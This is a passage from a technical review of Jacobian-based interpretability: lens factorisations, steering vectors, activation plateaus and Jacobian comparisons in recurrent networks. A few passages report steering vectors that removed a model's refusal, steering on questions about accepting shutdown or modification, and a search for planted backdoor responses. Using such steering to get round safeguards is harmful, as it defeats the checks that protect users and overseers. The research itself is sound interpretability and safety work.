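- the lag coherence, ρ_τ, as the average length of G(c)v divided by a
- the context coherence, ρ_c, as the length of Jv divided by the average length of G(c)v

Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate terms and leaves

‖Jv‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because an average of vectors can't be longer than the average of their lengths. The largest singular value of J is the maximum of this product over all directions v. Each later singular value is the maximum over directions perpendicular to those already found. A direction therefore ranks highly in the lens if the model responds strongly to it and the response points the same way at later tokens and in other contexts.

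Suppose there are two contexts and two lags, and the response to v is (2, 0) in every case except the second lag of the first context, where it is (0, 2). Every response has length 2, so a = 2. Averaging over lags gives (1, 1) in the first context and (2, 0) in the second. Their average length is 1.71, so the lag coherence is 0.85. Averaging these over contexts gives (1.5, 0.5), which has length 1.58, so the context coherence is 0.93. The product of the three factors is 1.58, which matches the length of the response averaged over both lags and contexts.

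The split depends on the order of averaging, as Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge. In this example, averaging over contexts first would swap the two coherences, giving 0.93 for lags and 0.85 for contexts. A moderate difference between them is therefore weak evidence about whether lags or contexts cause the cancellation.

The factorisation holds for any set of matrices, but it misses variation in the size of the response, because context coherence measures only agreement in direction. In the example with diag(4, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 4), the responses to the first coordinate are (4, 0) and (0.25, 0). They point the same way, so the context coherence is exactly 1, even though the gain differs sixteenfold between the inputs. Reporting the standard deviation of the response's length alongside the three factors would cover this case.

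### Tests with hidden states on a ring

Ostrow and colleagues tested the factorisation on hidden Markov models, random processes with a hidden state that influences the visible tokens. Most of their tests used three independent states, each moving around a ring of eight positions. At each step, a state either advances by a fixed amount, with some random jitter, or jumps to a random position. The probability that it advances is called its persistence. The tokens reveal the states only about 20% of the time, so a good predictor has to store what earlier tokens revealed and update it.

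The lens can be calculated exactly for the best possible predictor. A revealed state affects later predictions until the next reveal, and the effect fades faster if the persistence is low. If the state advances, the effect also rotates from one token to the next. If the state moves halfway around the ring at each step, the effect changes sign at every token and largely cancels when averaged over lags. With a persistence of 0.9, their formula gives a gain of 1.22 for a state that stays put, 0.40 for one that makes a quarter turn at each step and 0.29 for one that makes a half turn, although the effect has the same magnitude in all three cases.

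They then trained small transformers, with two layers and a width of 128, on the same data. Each experiment varied one factor between the three states and used eight training runs:

| What varied | Values | Did the lens rank the states as predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, which sets the magnitude | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | yes, in all runs |
| Turn per step, which sets the lag coherence | none, a quarter, a half | yes, except in one run at the second layer |
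| Consistency of a key that can invert the token's meaning, which sets the context coherence | 0, 0.75, 1 | yes, but with more noise |

The third experiment used states with only two positions and added a visible key indicating whether the next token shows the true state or its opposite. With a consistency of 0, the token means the opposite half the time, so the responses should cancel across contexts. The responses cancelled much less in the trained transformers than in the ideal predictor. Several leading directions of the lens also matched the key, or whether the current token revealed the states, rather than the hidden states.

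The formula also predicted how persistent a stationary state must be for the lens to rank it above a rotating one. Across 220 trained transformers, the ranking switched within about 0.07 of the predicted persistence, with errors of opposite sign at the two layers. This is reasonably good agreement for a demanding test, which requires a numerical threshold rather than just which state ranks higher.

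Ostrow and colleagues also showed that a different average can recover what the usual one suppresses. They multiplied the Jacobian at each lag by a complex number that rotates at a chosen speed, then averaged the results. The resulting lens gave the most weight to states that rotated at that speed. This result comes from a single training run, but it agrees with the formula. It shows that the bias toward slowly changing features comes from the averaging, not the model.

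They acknowledge that all these models and tasks are small, and they designed the tasks so that the factors could vary almost independently. They also argue that the theory explains some of Anthropic's results. For example, when Claude concentrates on one topic while writing about another, the topic it concentrates on should stay much the same from token to token and so have a high lag coherence. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known and did not measure the coherence in Claude. The Jacobians they computed for four language models could provide a first estimate of context coherence, but not of lag coherence, because they all measure effects exactly one token ahead.

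### Is the mean Jacobian a regression?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as a linear regression that predicts the model's average future output from its current hidden state. Their argument uses Stein's identity. For a function f of a Gaussian input h, and under mild conditions,

mean of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit to f over the whole distribution. For instance, when x is a standard Gaussian, the derivative of x³ averages 3, and the best linear fit to x³ also has a slope of 3. The identity is useful because it relates local derivatives to how f changes across large differences between inputs.

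The mean Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit when the inputs are Gaussian, but generally not otherwise. Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption on the grounds that hidden states contain extreme outliers. If 99% of the values of x come from a standard Gaussian and 1% from a Gaussian ten times as wide, the mean derivative of x³ is about 6, but the least-squares line has a slope of about 152 because the few outliers dominate the fit.

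Context is a second reason the mean Jacobian can differ from the slope of a regression on the hidden state h, and it would remain even if hidden states were Gaussian. Later outputs also depend on the vectors of other tokens, which are correlated with h because they come from the same text. The regression slope includes the effect of these correlated vectors, while the mean Jacobian measures only the effect of changing h. For example, suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from the other tokens and equals h in ordinary text. The Jacobian with respect to h is 1, because changing h alone leaves c unchanged, but the regression slope is 2.

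The tuned lens, another method for reading hidden states, is closer to a regression because it trains a linear map with a constant term at each layer to match the model's final output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer. We would expect this if the final answer can be predicted from a hidden state before the model has worked it out in words. The two methods also differ in their training target, so comparing them isn't a clean test of the regression interpretation.

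Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the error from non-Gaussian inputs and report that both this error and the error from nonlinearity shrink towards the last layers of Qwen3-8B. Both trends are plausible because less computation remains after those layers. However, their total error has no clear meaning, because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope, which are in different units. Multiplying all hidden states and outputs by ten would increase the first a hundredfold and leave the second unchanged.

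Their measurements of which Jacobians dominate the average are more informative. For each pair of tokens, they computed the squared norm of the Jacobian from the earlier token to the later one. A small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the sum of these squared norms. The large Jacobians tend to relate a token to itself or to a near neighbour, or to involve a few special positions that influence or depend on many tokens.

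A few contexts with large gains can dominate the mean Jacobian. If 99 Jacobians scale a direction by 0.5 and one scales it by 100, with all responses pointing the same way, the mean gain is about 1.5 and the single outlier contributes two-thirds of it. A direction can therefore rank highly in the lens even if its gain is small in most contexts.

Yan and colleagues tried building the lens from only selected pairs. The table shows two scores, averaged over six tasks. The first is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, that rank the correct next token first. The second measures how widely an unspoken intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens, across layers and positions.

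| Pairs included in the average | Next token | Intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| The 20% with the largest norms | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| The 1% with the largest norms | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Each token with itself only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| All except each token with itself | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping the largest 20% helps on average, but it slightly lowers the score for intermediate concepts on multi-step questions. The results come from one model and 200 texts, with no repeated fits to show how much the scores vary. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

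A lens built only from pairs of each token with itself does nearly as well as the full average, even though these pairs make up only 1.6% of all pairs in a 128-token text. This result fits poorly with accounts that emphasise future tokens. Only the Jacobians for these pairs include the skip connection's identity matrix. The theory of Ostrow and colleagues starts at a lag of one token, so it leaves out the pairs that seem to matter most here.

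### A failed test on GPT-2

An independent test compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's most likely next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the small model's early layers, it typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43.

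A programming error is an unlikely explanation. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched finite differences to within about one part in a million. Increasing the number of texts used for the fit from 30 to 150 made little difference.

The main weakness of the test is that it scores the lens on next-token prediction. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to study whether models recognise danger, warns against treating the lens's readout as a prediction of the next token, because it shows what the model could go on to say. When the lens ranks "spiders" first on the spider prompt, it has succeeded, but a next-token test counts this as a failure. The test also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well. It did not include unspoken intermediate steps or exchanges of concepts, which provide the main evidence for the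 lens in larger models.

A second score, closer to the lens's purpose, measured the probability given to the tokens that appeared one to five places later. The Jacobian lens did worse on this score too, and in the small model its probabilities were typically thousands of times lower. This result is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a single layer, and the score still rewards predicting exact tokens, many of which are commas and other common ones.

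Excluding the first 32 tokens of each text from the average improved the typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. This was still much worse than the logit lens, but the improvement suggests that Jacobians from the start of the text had distorted the mean. GPT-2 has a few coordinates with extremely large values, which may contribute to the distortion. By contrast, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger model. The GPT-2 result is good evidence that the lens predicts next tokens poorly in small models, but weak evidence about its other uses.

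### Averages within groups

Averaging Jacobians over inputs keeps the responses that contexts share, along with any that are very large in a few contexts, and suppresses the responses that distinguish one context from another. The mean Jacobian is therefore suitable for finding concepts the model can use in many situations, but not for studying how the response changes with the input, because averaging removes that change.

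Averaging Jacobians within groups of similar inputs preserves more of the variation between inputs than averaging over all inputs at once. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters and computes a mean Jacobian for each. The total variance splits into variance between the cluster means, which this method keeps, and variance within clusters, which it still loses.

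Comparing two task conditions by their mean Jacobians has the same limit. Suppose the Jacobian is always diag(2.125, 2.125) under one condition, while under the other it is diag(4, 0.25) for half the inputs and diag(0.25, 4) for the rest. Both means are diag(2.125, 2.125), so everything computed from them is also identical, including the singular directions and any lens readout. Yet the layer shrinks changes only under the second condition, where at every input it reduces changes in one of the two coordinates to a quarter of their size.

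## Do strongly amplified directions affect what a model does?

A large singular value means that a model strongly amplifies changes along some direction, but it doesn't by itself show that the amount of that direction in the hidden state affects what the model writes.

A strongly amplified direction may have little effect on the output because real hidden states hardly vary along it. If the gain is 10 but the states have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along the direction, it contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 to the output. A direction with a gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 contributes twenty times as much.

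Later layers may also cancel the response. A Jacobian across several blocks accounts for cancellation between those blocks, but not for the effects of layers after them.

Finally, real changes in the hidden state may be too large for the linear approximation. Jaca and colleagues measured a nearly linear response to small displacements, but two real hidden states usually differ by much more. Suppose a step of size r produces a response of 3·tanh(r) along one direction and 0.1r + r³ along another. The singular values at r = 0 are 3 and 0.1, but a step of size 2 produces responses of 2.9 and 8.2, so the direction with the smaller singular value has the larger effect.

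Adding the direction to the hidden state while the model runs is a more direct test. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. Researchers usually make one by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaging the differences between the hidden states. The leading input directions of the Jacobian between two layers can also serve as steering vectors, because they have the largest effect on the later layer, to first order.

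### Searching for large effects

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for strongly amplified directions without computing a Jacobian. They added a vector of fixed length R at every token of an early layer and adjusted it by gradient ascent to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. They reasoned that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, later computations probably use it.

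For most prompts, adding a vector of intermediate length gave fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer. Random vectors of the same length typically led the model to rephrase that answer, if they changed it at all. The researchers had expected that small vectors might do nothing and large ones might produce gibberish.

One experiment used Qwen-1.8B, a small base model. The prompt contained an example answered without any working, followed by a product of two sums to calculate, such as (5 + 6) × (2 + 7). The model answered 11% of these questions correctly. Of the 32 vectors learned from this one prompt, 7 made the model reason step by step, and one of these raised accuracy to 63% on questions with other numbers.

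They also fine-tuned the model to give strange responses to certain inputs, such as professing a love of cheese when the first two numbers were both 0. Among 100 vectors learned from an ordinary prompt and chosen for their large effect on a later layer, only 5 brought out one of the two planted responses in the base model, and only 3 did so in the chat version. Most of the others produced noisy versions of the usual reasoning. The search never found a subtler planted fault, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication for certain numbers.

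### The same search for very small steps

When R is very small, the exact solution to the search lies along the leading input direction of J. Adding a vector θ changes the later layer by Jθ, and the squared length of that change, θᵀJᵀJθ, is largest when θ points in this direction.

Mack later wrote in a comment that he hadn't tried the Jacobian's first singular vector, but had tried the leading eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, at θ = 0. On one prompt in Qwen-1.8B, they did nothing interesting, whatever length he scaled them to. For the version of the objective he used, the expression above gives a Hessian of 2JᵀJ, where J stacks the responses at all tokens. The eigenvectors of this Hessian are J's input singular vectors, so by this derivation he had already tested the leading ones.

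*Deep causal transcoding* (2024) tested the singular vectors of the Jacobian of a later layer's average change over tokens and prompts. The main comparison measured how far vectors from different methods shifted Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat from refusing towards complying on requests outside the training set. The singular vectors gave the least promising results. Vectors from a method that also used larger steps, and so captured curvature, generalised better.

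Mack's explanation is that singular vectors have to be perpendicular, while the directions a model uses may overlap. For example, suppose a model responds equally strongly to two directions 60 degrees apart, and the two responses are perpendicular. The leading singular vector then lies halfway between the two directions, 30 degrees from each, with a singular value of 1.22. The second points along their difference and has a singular value of 0.71. Neither singular vector matches either of the two original directions.

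Consistent with this, an approximation using a random 32-dimensional projection of the later layer often gave more useful vectors than the exact Jacobian. Mack also notes that singular vectors worked better in image generators, where earlier research found about 32 interpretable directions.

### Power steering

A more recent method, power steering, again uses singular vectors. It finds the 12 leading input directions of the Jacobian between two layers by power iteration, which takes about 15 passes through the model. That is few enough to make testing every pair of layers practical. For one prompt in Qwen3-8B, the whole search took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

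The strongest result came from Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same kind of arithmetic question, where the best vector from a search of all 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the best of many candidates tends to do worse when tested again. This vector came from the Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 25. The table shows further tests of it and of another vector, which came from the Jacobian from layer 9 to layer 18.

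| Task | Vector from layers 7 to 25 | Vector from layers 9 to 18 | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Two-digit addition | 71.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Three variables | 85.0% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Chained operations | 83.8% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Easy word problems | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Hard word problems | 68.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

The gains on the first four tasks are far too large to be an effect of selection. The model already got 97.5% of direct multiplications right, so the vectors didn't teach it arithmetic. They seem to have changed how it handled this question format, and they made it worse at hard word problems.

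Both vectors were the second singular vector for their pair of layers. The first singular vector, which the model amplifies more, served as the example of an unhelpful vector. The experiment also measured how much of each vector the source layer's feed-forward output contained without steering, compared with random directions. On questions like the original, the output contained 3.7 times as much of the useful vector from layer 7 as of a random direction, but only 0.34 times as much of the more strongly amplified vector. This is a direct example of a strongly amplified direction that real activations hardly contain. However, it comes from only a few vectors, and the random directions were equally likely to point anywhere, so the comparison doesn't account for activations varying much more along some directions than others.

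In Qwen3-8B, a vector's singular value was a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. Lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed the predicted token probabilities more than higher-ranked ones did. Some large changes in the probabilities only altered the formatting or inserted one nonsensical token before an otherwise normal answer. On one prompt that the model normally refused, the first singular vector at six different source layers removed the refusal. On stories and code, most vectors affected only style or format.

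Another experiment compared steering methods on Qwen3-14B, using 60 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets about whether the model would accept being changed or shut down. The singular vectors did about as well as vectors from Mack and Turner's search, and both shifted the answers more than a vector made from activation differences did. But at large strengths they also made more answers unclear, which the activation-difference vector did not. With every method, the unwanted answer still scored higher on many questions.

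Decomposing the sum of the Jacobians from 32 prompts, which gives the same directions as decomposing their mean, worked no better than using one prompt.

This comparison is weak evidence for any ranking of the methods. With 60 questions, a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The experimenter also used the evaluation questions to choose the best of 12 vectors for each search method. The activation-difference vector was not chosen this way, and it came from a different layer. The experiment also did not include random vectors of the same size for comparison.

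Power steering and Mack's poor results are compatible. Useful directions can appear among the leading singular vectors, but a direction's rank doesn't show whether it is useful, so someone who tries only the first few at one pair of layers may find nothing. Searching thousands of candidates and checking the text each one produces is a much better way to find useful directions, but this method identifies them mainly by their effect on the text.

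### Plateaus around real activations

Steering vectors are large. In power steering, setting the strength to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream vector gave more consistent results across layers than using a fixed strength. Adding a perpendicular vector of that size turns the residual stream vector by about 19 degrees. The Jacobian describes the response to small changes, so whether it still describes the response to a change this large needs testing.

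Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated hidden states in an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. When they started from real hidden states, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 0.68 times its length. They call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started from artificial states, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the predictions began to change immediately.

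Part of the flatness comes from the measure, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, even in a linear model. This doesn't explain the difference between real and artificial states. Heimersheim and Mendel also measured distances between late-layer activations, which in a linear model would grow in proportion to the size of a step in a straight line. A plateau in this distance therefore means the gain is lower near the real state than further away. The Jacobian at that state doesn't show where the flat region ends.

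Later studies found similar behaviour in larger models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, report stable regions in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The boundaries of these regions appear to sharpen with more training compute. *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that the output responds little to changes in activations within a region but strongly at its edge. The regions also seem to be much larger than the polytopes studied in earlier work, which are small regions where a network's units stay in the same state.

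In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the feed-forward parts. The plateaus disappeared when they held the feed-forward outputs fixed, but not when they held the attention outputs fixed. Plateaus also appeared in a model without normalisation.

One proposed explanation for the plateaus is error correction. A model may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to others. Later layers would need to suppress this noise, which would produce a plateau, but other forms of learned robustness could produce one too. The plateaus may also depend on properties of real activations that researchers can't yet reproduce. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial hidden states from the features found by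 a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each state as a sum of a few directions. These artificial states did not have plateaus like those of real states.

### Random directions and activation differences

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving towards another real hidden state changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one. This result is weak evidence that the model responds especially strongly to meaningful directions. Lee (2024) reported that the baseline was flawed because its directions included subtracting the original hidden state. Directions that include this subtraction change the output more on average than those that don't (*Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, 2024). Heimersheim later added a note that the original difference might be largely due to the baseline.

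Isotropic random directions were an even worse control. They had much less effect than random directions with the covariance of real activations, so almost any direction taken from real activations would seem to have an unusually large effect by comparison.

*Finding features in transformers* (2026) tested steering vectors made from activation differences in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The vectors represented a change of language, programming language or gender. They produced much stronger responses than random directions or sparse autoencoder features, both of which needed much larger steps.

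Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked a more specific question, which was whether a model responds more strongly to meaningful directions than to mixtures of them. They rotated hidden states at layer 2 and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the network crossed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they fitted

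(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions at the threshold, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. If p = 2, the model treats mixtures like the pure directions once their separate sensitivities are accounted for. If p is larger, a mixture needs a larger push. The table gives the mean exponents for Gemma 2 9B. The last column, derived here from the formula, shows how much further an even mixture has to go than if p were 2.

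| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences for a concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Mack and Turner's search | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

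The controls are much better than in the earlier work. One uses differences between random texts, which have the same statistical structure as the concept directions but no shared meaning, and their exponent is close to 2. The result for concept directions held in five other models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and when the researchers varied the layers, thresholds and response measures. The exponent also fell towards 2 as they rotated the concept directions towards random ones. However, the effect is a difference of only a few per cent in the required push, which is weak evidence about behaviour.

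Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret an exponent p above 2 as a preference that a quadratic response can't produce. The squared response of a Jacobian, ‖Jv‖², is quadratic, but it gives p = 2 only if the responses to the two directions are perpendicular. Their formula implies that a perfectly linear response would also require a 6.2% larger push for an even mixture if the cosine between the two responses were −0.11. Reversing one of the two directions and repeating the fit would help distinguish these explanations, because the cosine would change sign, while a real preference for pure directions would remain.

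They also warn against using the exponent to search for features. In preliminary tests, maximising it led to directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### A convincing causal test

The design proposed here begins by matching the size of the perturbations. To turn a hidden state x by an angle α towards a direction d without changing its length, replace it with

x cos α + ‖x‖ d⊥ sin α

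where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to x, scaled to length 1. Keeping the length fixed matters because changes of angle and changes of length have different effects. In Pythia models, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changes of angle did up to 42.9 times as much damage to next-token prediction, while changes of length did more damage to grammatical agreement. The test should cover several angles, including ones as small as the differences between real hidden states on similar prompts. It should also use both d and −d, because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary and the two can have different effects.

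The controls should include isotropic random directions, differences between the activations for unrelated texts, and the directions along which activations vary most. They should also include low-gain singular vectors of the same Jacobian, which would show whether amplification matters, and a random direction scaled up until it changes the later layer as much as the high-gain singular vector does. If the scaled random direction and the high-gain singular vector have the same effect on behaviour, the singular vector disturbs the model with a smaller change but has no special role in the behaviour.

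A researcher who searches many vectors should also search an equal number of random controls, since the best of thousands of random vectors may also have a striking effect. The researcher should choose the vector, layer and angle on one set of prompts, then test them once on another. If the original search were no better than a random one, its chosen vector would have a 1% chance of outperforming the winners of 99 equally large random searches.

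Researchers also have to choose the measure of behaviour in advance. For arithmetic, they could measure the share of correct answers and, separately, fluency. Changes in token probabilities aren't enough, since large changes under power steering made little difference to the text. The results should show the effect on each prompt as well as the average. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors work on average, but their effects vary between samples and are unreliable for many behaviours.

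Even a vector that passes all these tests might not be one the model normally uses. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code (*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*). These vectors can't all be close to a single "write code" direction, because the squared cosines between that direction and 800 perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine is at most about 0.035. The model must respond either to a very small component of each vector or to many different directions.

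One can test whether the model uses a direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with that component's average over other prompts. If the model relies on the direction, this should weaken the behaviour on prompts that usually elicit it, and restoring the original component should bring the behaviour back. Doing the same for control directions whose components vary as much across prompts should have less effect. A null result would be harder to interpret, because other directions may carry the same information.

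## What have comparisons between task conditions found?

One can test whether a network responds differently under two conditions by computing its Jacobian in each and comparing the two matrices. The clearest examples come from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Several recent comparisons in language models instead use a single number as a proxy for the Jacobian, or apply one mean Jacobian to the activations from every condition.

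A recurrent network computes its new state from the previous state and the current input, h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), so it has two Jacobians. The recurrent Jacobian describes how the new state changes when the previous state changes, and the input Jacobian describes how the new state changes when the input changes. Both depend on the state, so an instruction or an earlier word can change how the network responds to later inputs even though the weights stay the same.

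### Selecting motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaque monkeys to report either the main direction or the main colour of a display of moving coloured dots, depending on a cue. The same display could therefore require different answers. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex showed no sign that the brain filtered out the irrelevant evidence before it reached this area.

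They then trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. In such a network, as *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* describes it, two noisy inputs carry the motion and colour evidence, and two context inputs specify which one to use. The trained network's output added up the relevant evidence over time and ignored the rest. The analysis of how it did so has four steps:

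1. Fix the context input, switch off the motion and colour inputs, and find the states that an update leaves unchanged, called fixed points. They lie roughly along a line, and the network stores the evidence so far as a position on that line.
2. Compute the recurrent Jacobian J at one of these points. One eigenvalue is close to 1, so a change along the line persists. The others are smaller in size, so other changes fade.
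3. Find the left eigenvector s for the eigenvalue near 1, which satisfies sᵀJ ≈ sᵀ. Mante and colleagues call it the selection vector.
4. Compare s with the directions in which the motion and colour inputs push the state.

Let ρ be the direction of the line, scaled so that s · ρ = 1. If an input pushes the state by b, the push becomes Jᵏb after k more updates. The other components fade, so this approaches (s · b)ρ. The selection vector s therefore determines how much of each input the network keeps.

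Mante and colleagues concluded that context changes which input the network selects through these dynamics, and that the other input still enters the network. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) repeated the analysis with a newer method. In each context, the selection vector again had a large component along the relevant input and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

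A small example, constructed here, shows that this kind of change can leave the eigenvalues of J the same. The three coordinates are the stored evidence, the motion input and the colour input. In the motion context, let J have the rows (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). Applying J repeatedly turns a change in the motion input, (0, 1, 0), into (0.5, 0.5, 0), then (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the result approaches (1, 0, 0), so the network stores the change in full. A change in the colour input halves at every step and disappears. In the colour context, let the first row be (1, 0, 0.5) instead, so that the network stores the colour change and the motion change disappears. J has eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in both contexts.

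The two matrices have the same singular values (about 1.14, 0.50 and 0.44) and the same eigenvalues (1, 0.5 and 0.5), so comparing their spectra could not show that the network has completely changed which evidence it uses. But their singular directions differ. Over many steps, the cumulative Jacobian approaches ρsᵀ, whose leading input direction is the selection vector s.

### Can the mechanism be identified?

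Later work questioned whether the monkeys' brains use this mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted linear models to the recordings (*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, 2024). A model in which context changes the recurrent dynamics fitted as well as one in which context slightly changes the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* also states that existing recordings are insufficient to tell the two apart.

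Artificial networks avoid part of this problem because their weights are known and their Jacobians can be computed exactly. But the result still depends on where the state is measured. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)* (2023) compares measuring it before and after each unit's nonlinearity. Let W be the recurrent weights, B the input weights, and D the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes, which vary with context. Before the nonlinearity, the recurrent Jacobian is WD and the input Jacobian is B. After it, they are DW and DB. The input Jacobian therefore depends on context only when the state is measured after the nonlinearity, even though the network is the same.

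WD and DW have the same eigenvalues but generally not the same singular values. If W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and D has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, the spectral norm is about 1.00 for WD and 1.41 for DW. Comparisons of singular values between conditions therefore have to measure the state at the same place in both.

### How "not" changes the response to the next word

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) compared Jacobians before and after single words. Its main network was a gated recurrent unit (a recurrent network with learned gates that control how it updates its state), trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) had found that such networks track the sentiment of the text so far as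 a position along a line of approximate fixed points. "Good" and "bad" move the state in opposite directions along this line, but that doesn't explain how the network handles "not bad".

They started from one point h* on the line, fed in a single word, and computed the input Jacobian at the resulting state h_mod. Then they subtracted the input Jacobian at h*:

ΔJ = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*)

Each word in the vocabulary has its own input coordinate, so each column of J_inp approximates the network's response to one word. ΔJ therefore shows how the first word changes the response to every possible next word. Each comparison starts from the same h*, so differences between these matrices come only from the first word.

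They did this for the 10,000 most common words and measured the size of ΔJ as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most words had small values, but a long tail of words had large ones, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". The tail also included "worst" and "poisoning", which are not obvious modifiers. This may be because the measure counts changes in the response to all 90,000 words in the vocabulary, including changes that don't affect the verdict.

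To isolate the changes that affect the sentiment score, they multiplied ΔJ by the weights w that convert the network's state into that score. For a next word x, wᵀΔJx is the change in how much x adds to the score. If "good" normally adds 1 but subtracts 1 after "not", the change is −2. They calculated this for 100 positive and 100 negative words. The values were near zero after "the". After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" shifted both towards the opposite sentiment.

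The modifiers moved the state off the line, and it returned over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these movements, and effects along them faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximated the input Jacobian as its value on the line plus a few fixed matrices, each scaled by how far the state had moved in one direction. One matrix captured 83% of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96%, and three 98%.

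Causal tests support this account. Removing the two-dimensional modifier component from the state at every step disrupted how the network handled modifiers but not how it added up positive and negative words. The network's learned initial state acts like "extremely" and gives early words more weight. In a second test, removing the modifier component from this initial state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing a random two-dimensional component had no effect. The drop is tiny, but the random control strengthens the evidence that these particular directions matter.

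They also added decaying modifier effects to a simple classifier that otherwise ignores word order. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the recurrent network. This is good evidence that these effects explain most of the accuracy the network gains from context on this dataset.

Comparing only the singular values of J_inp could have missed much of this. If a word exactly reversed the response to every later word, J_inp would become −J_inp and its singular values would stay the same, even though ΔJ would be twice as large as J_inp. The method succeeded because it compared the matrices entry by entry and then examined how the difference affected the output.

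### Transformer layers that oppose the previous layer

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared Jacobians within a transformer. They grouped pairs of adjacent layers by whether the second layer opposed the first on a given token, rather than by task.

A layer's contribution is the vector it adds to the residual stream. One study measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of different layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of adjacent layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or had positive cosine similarity. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

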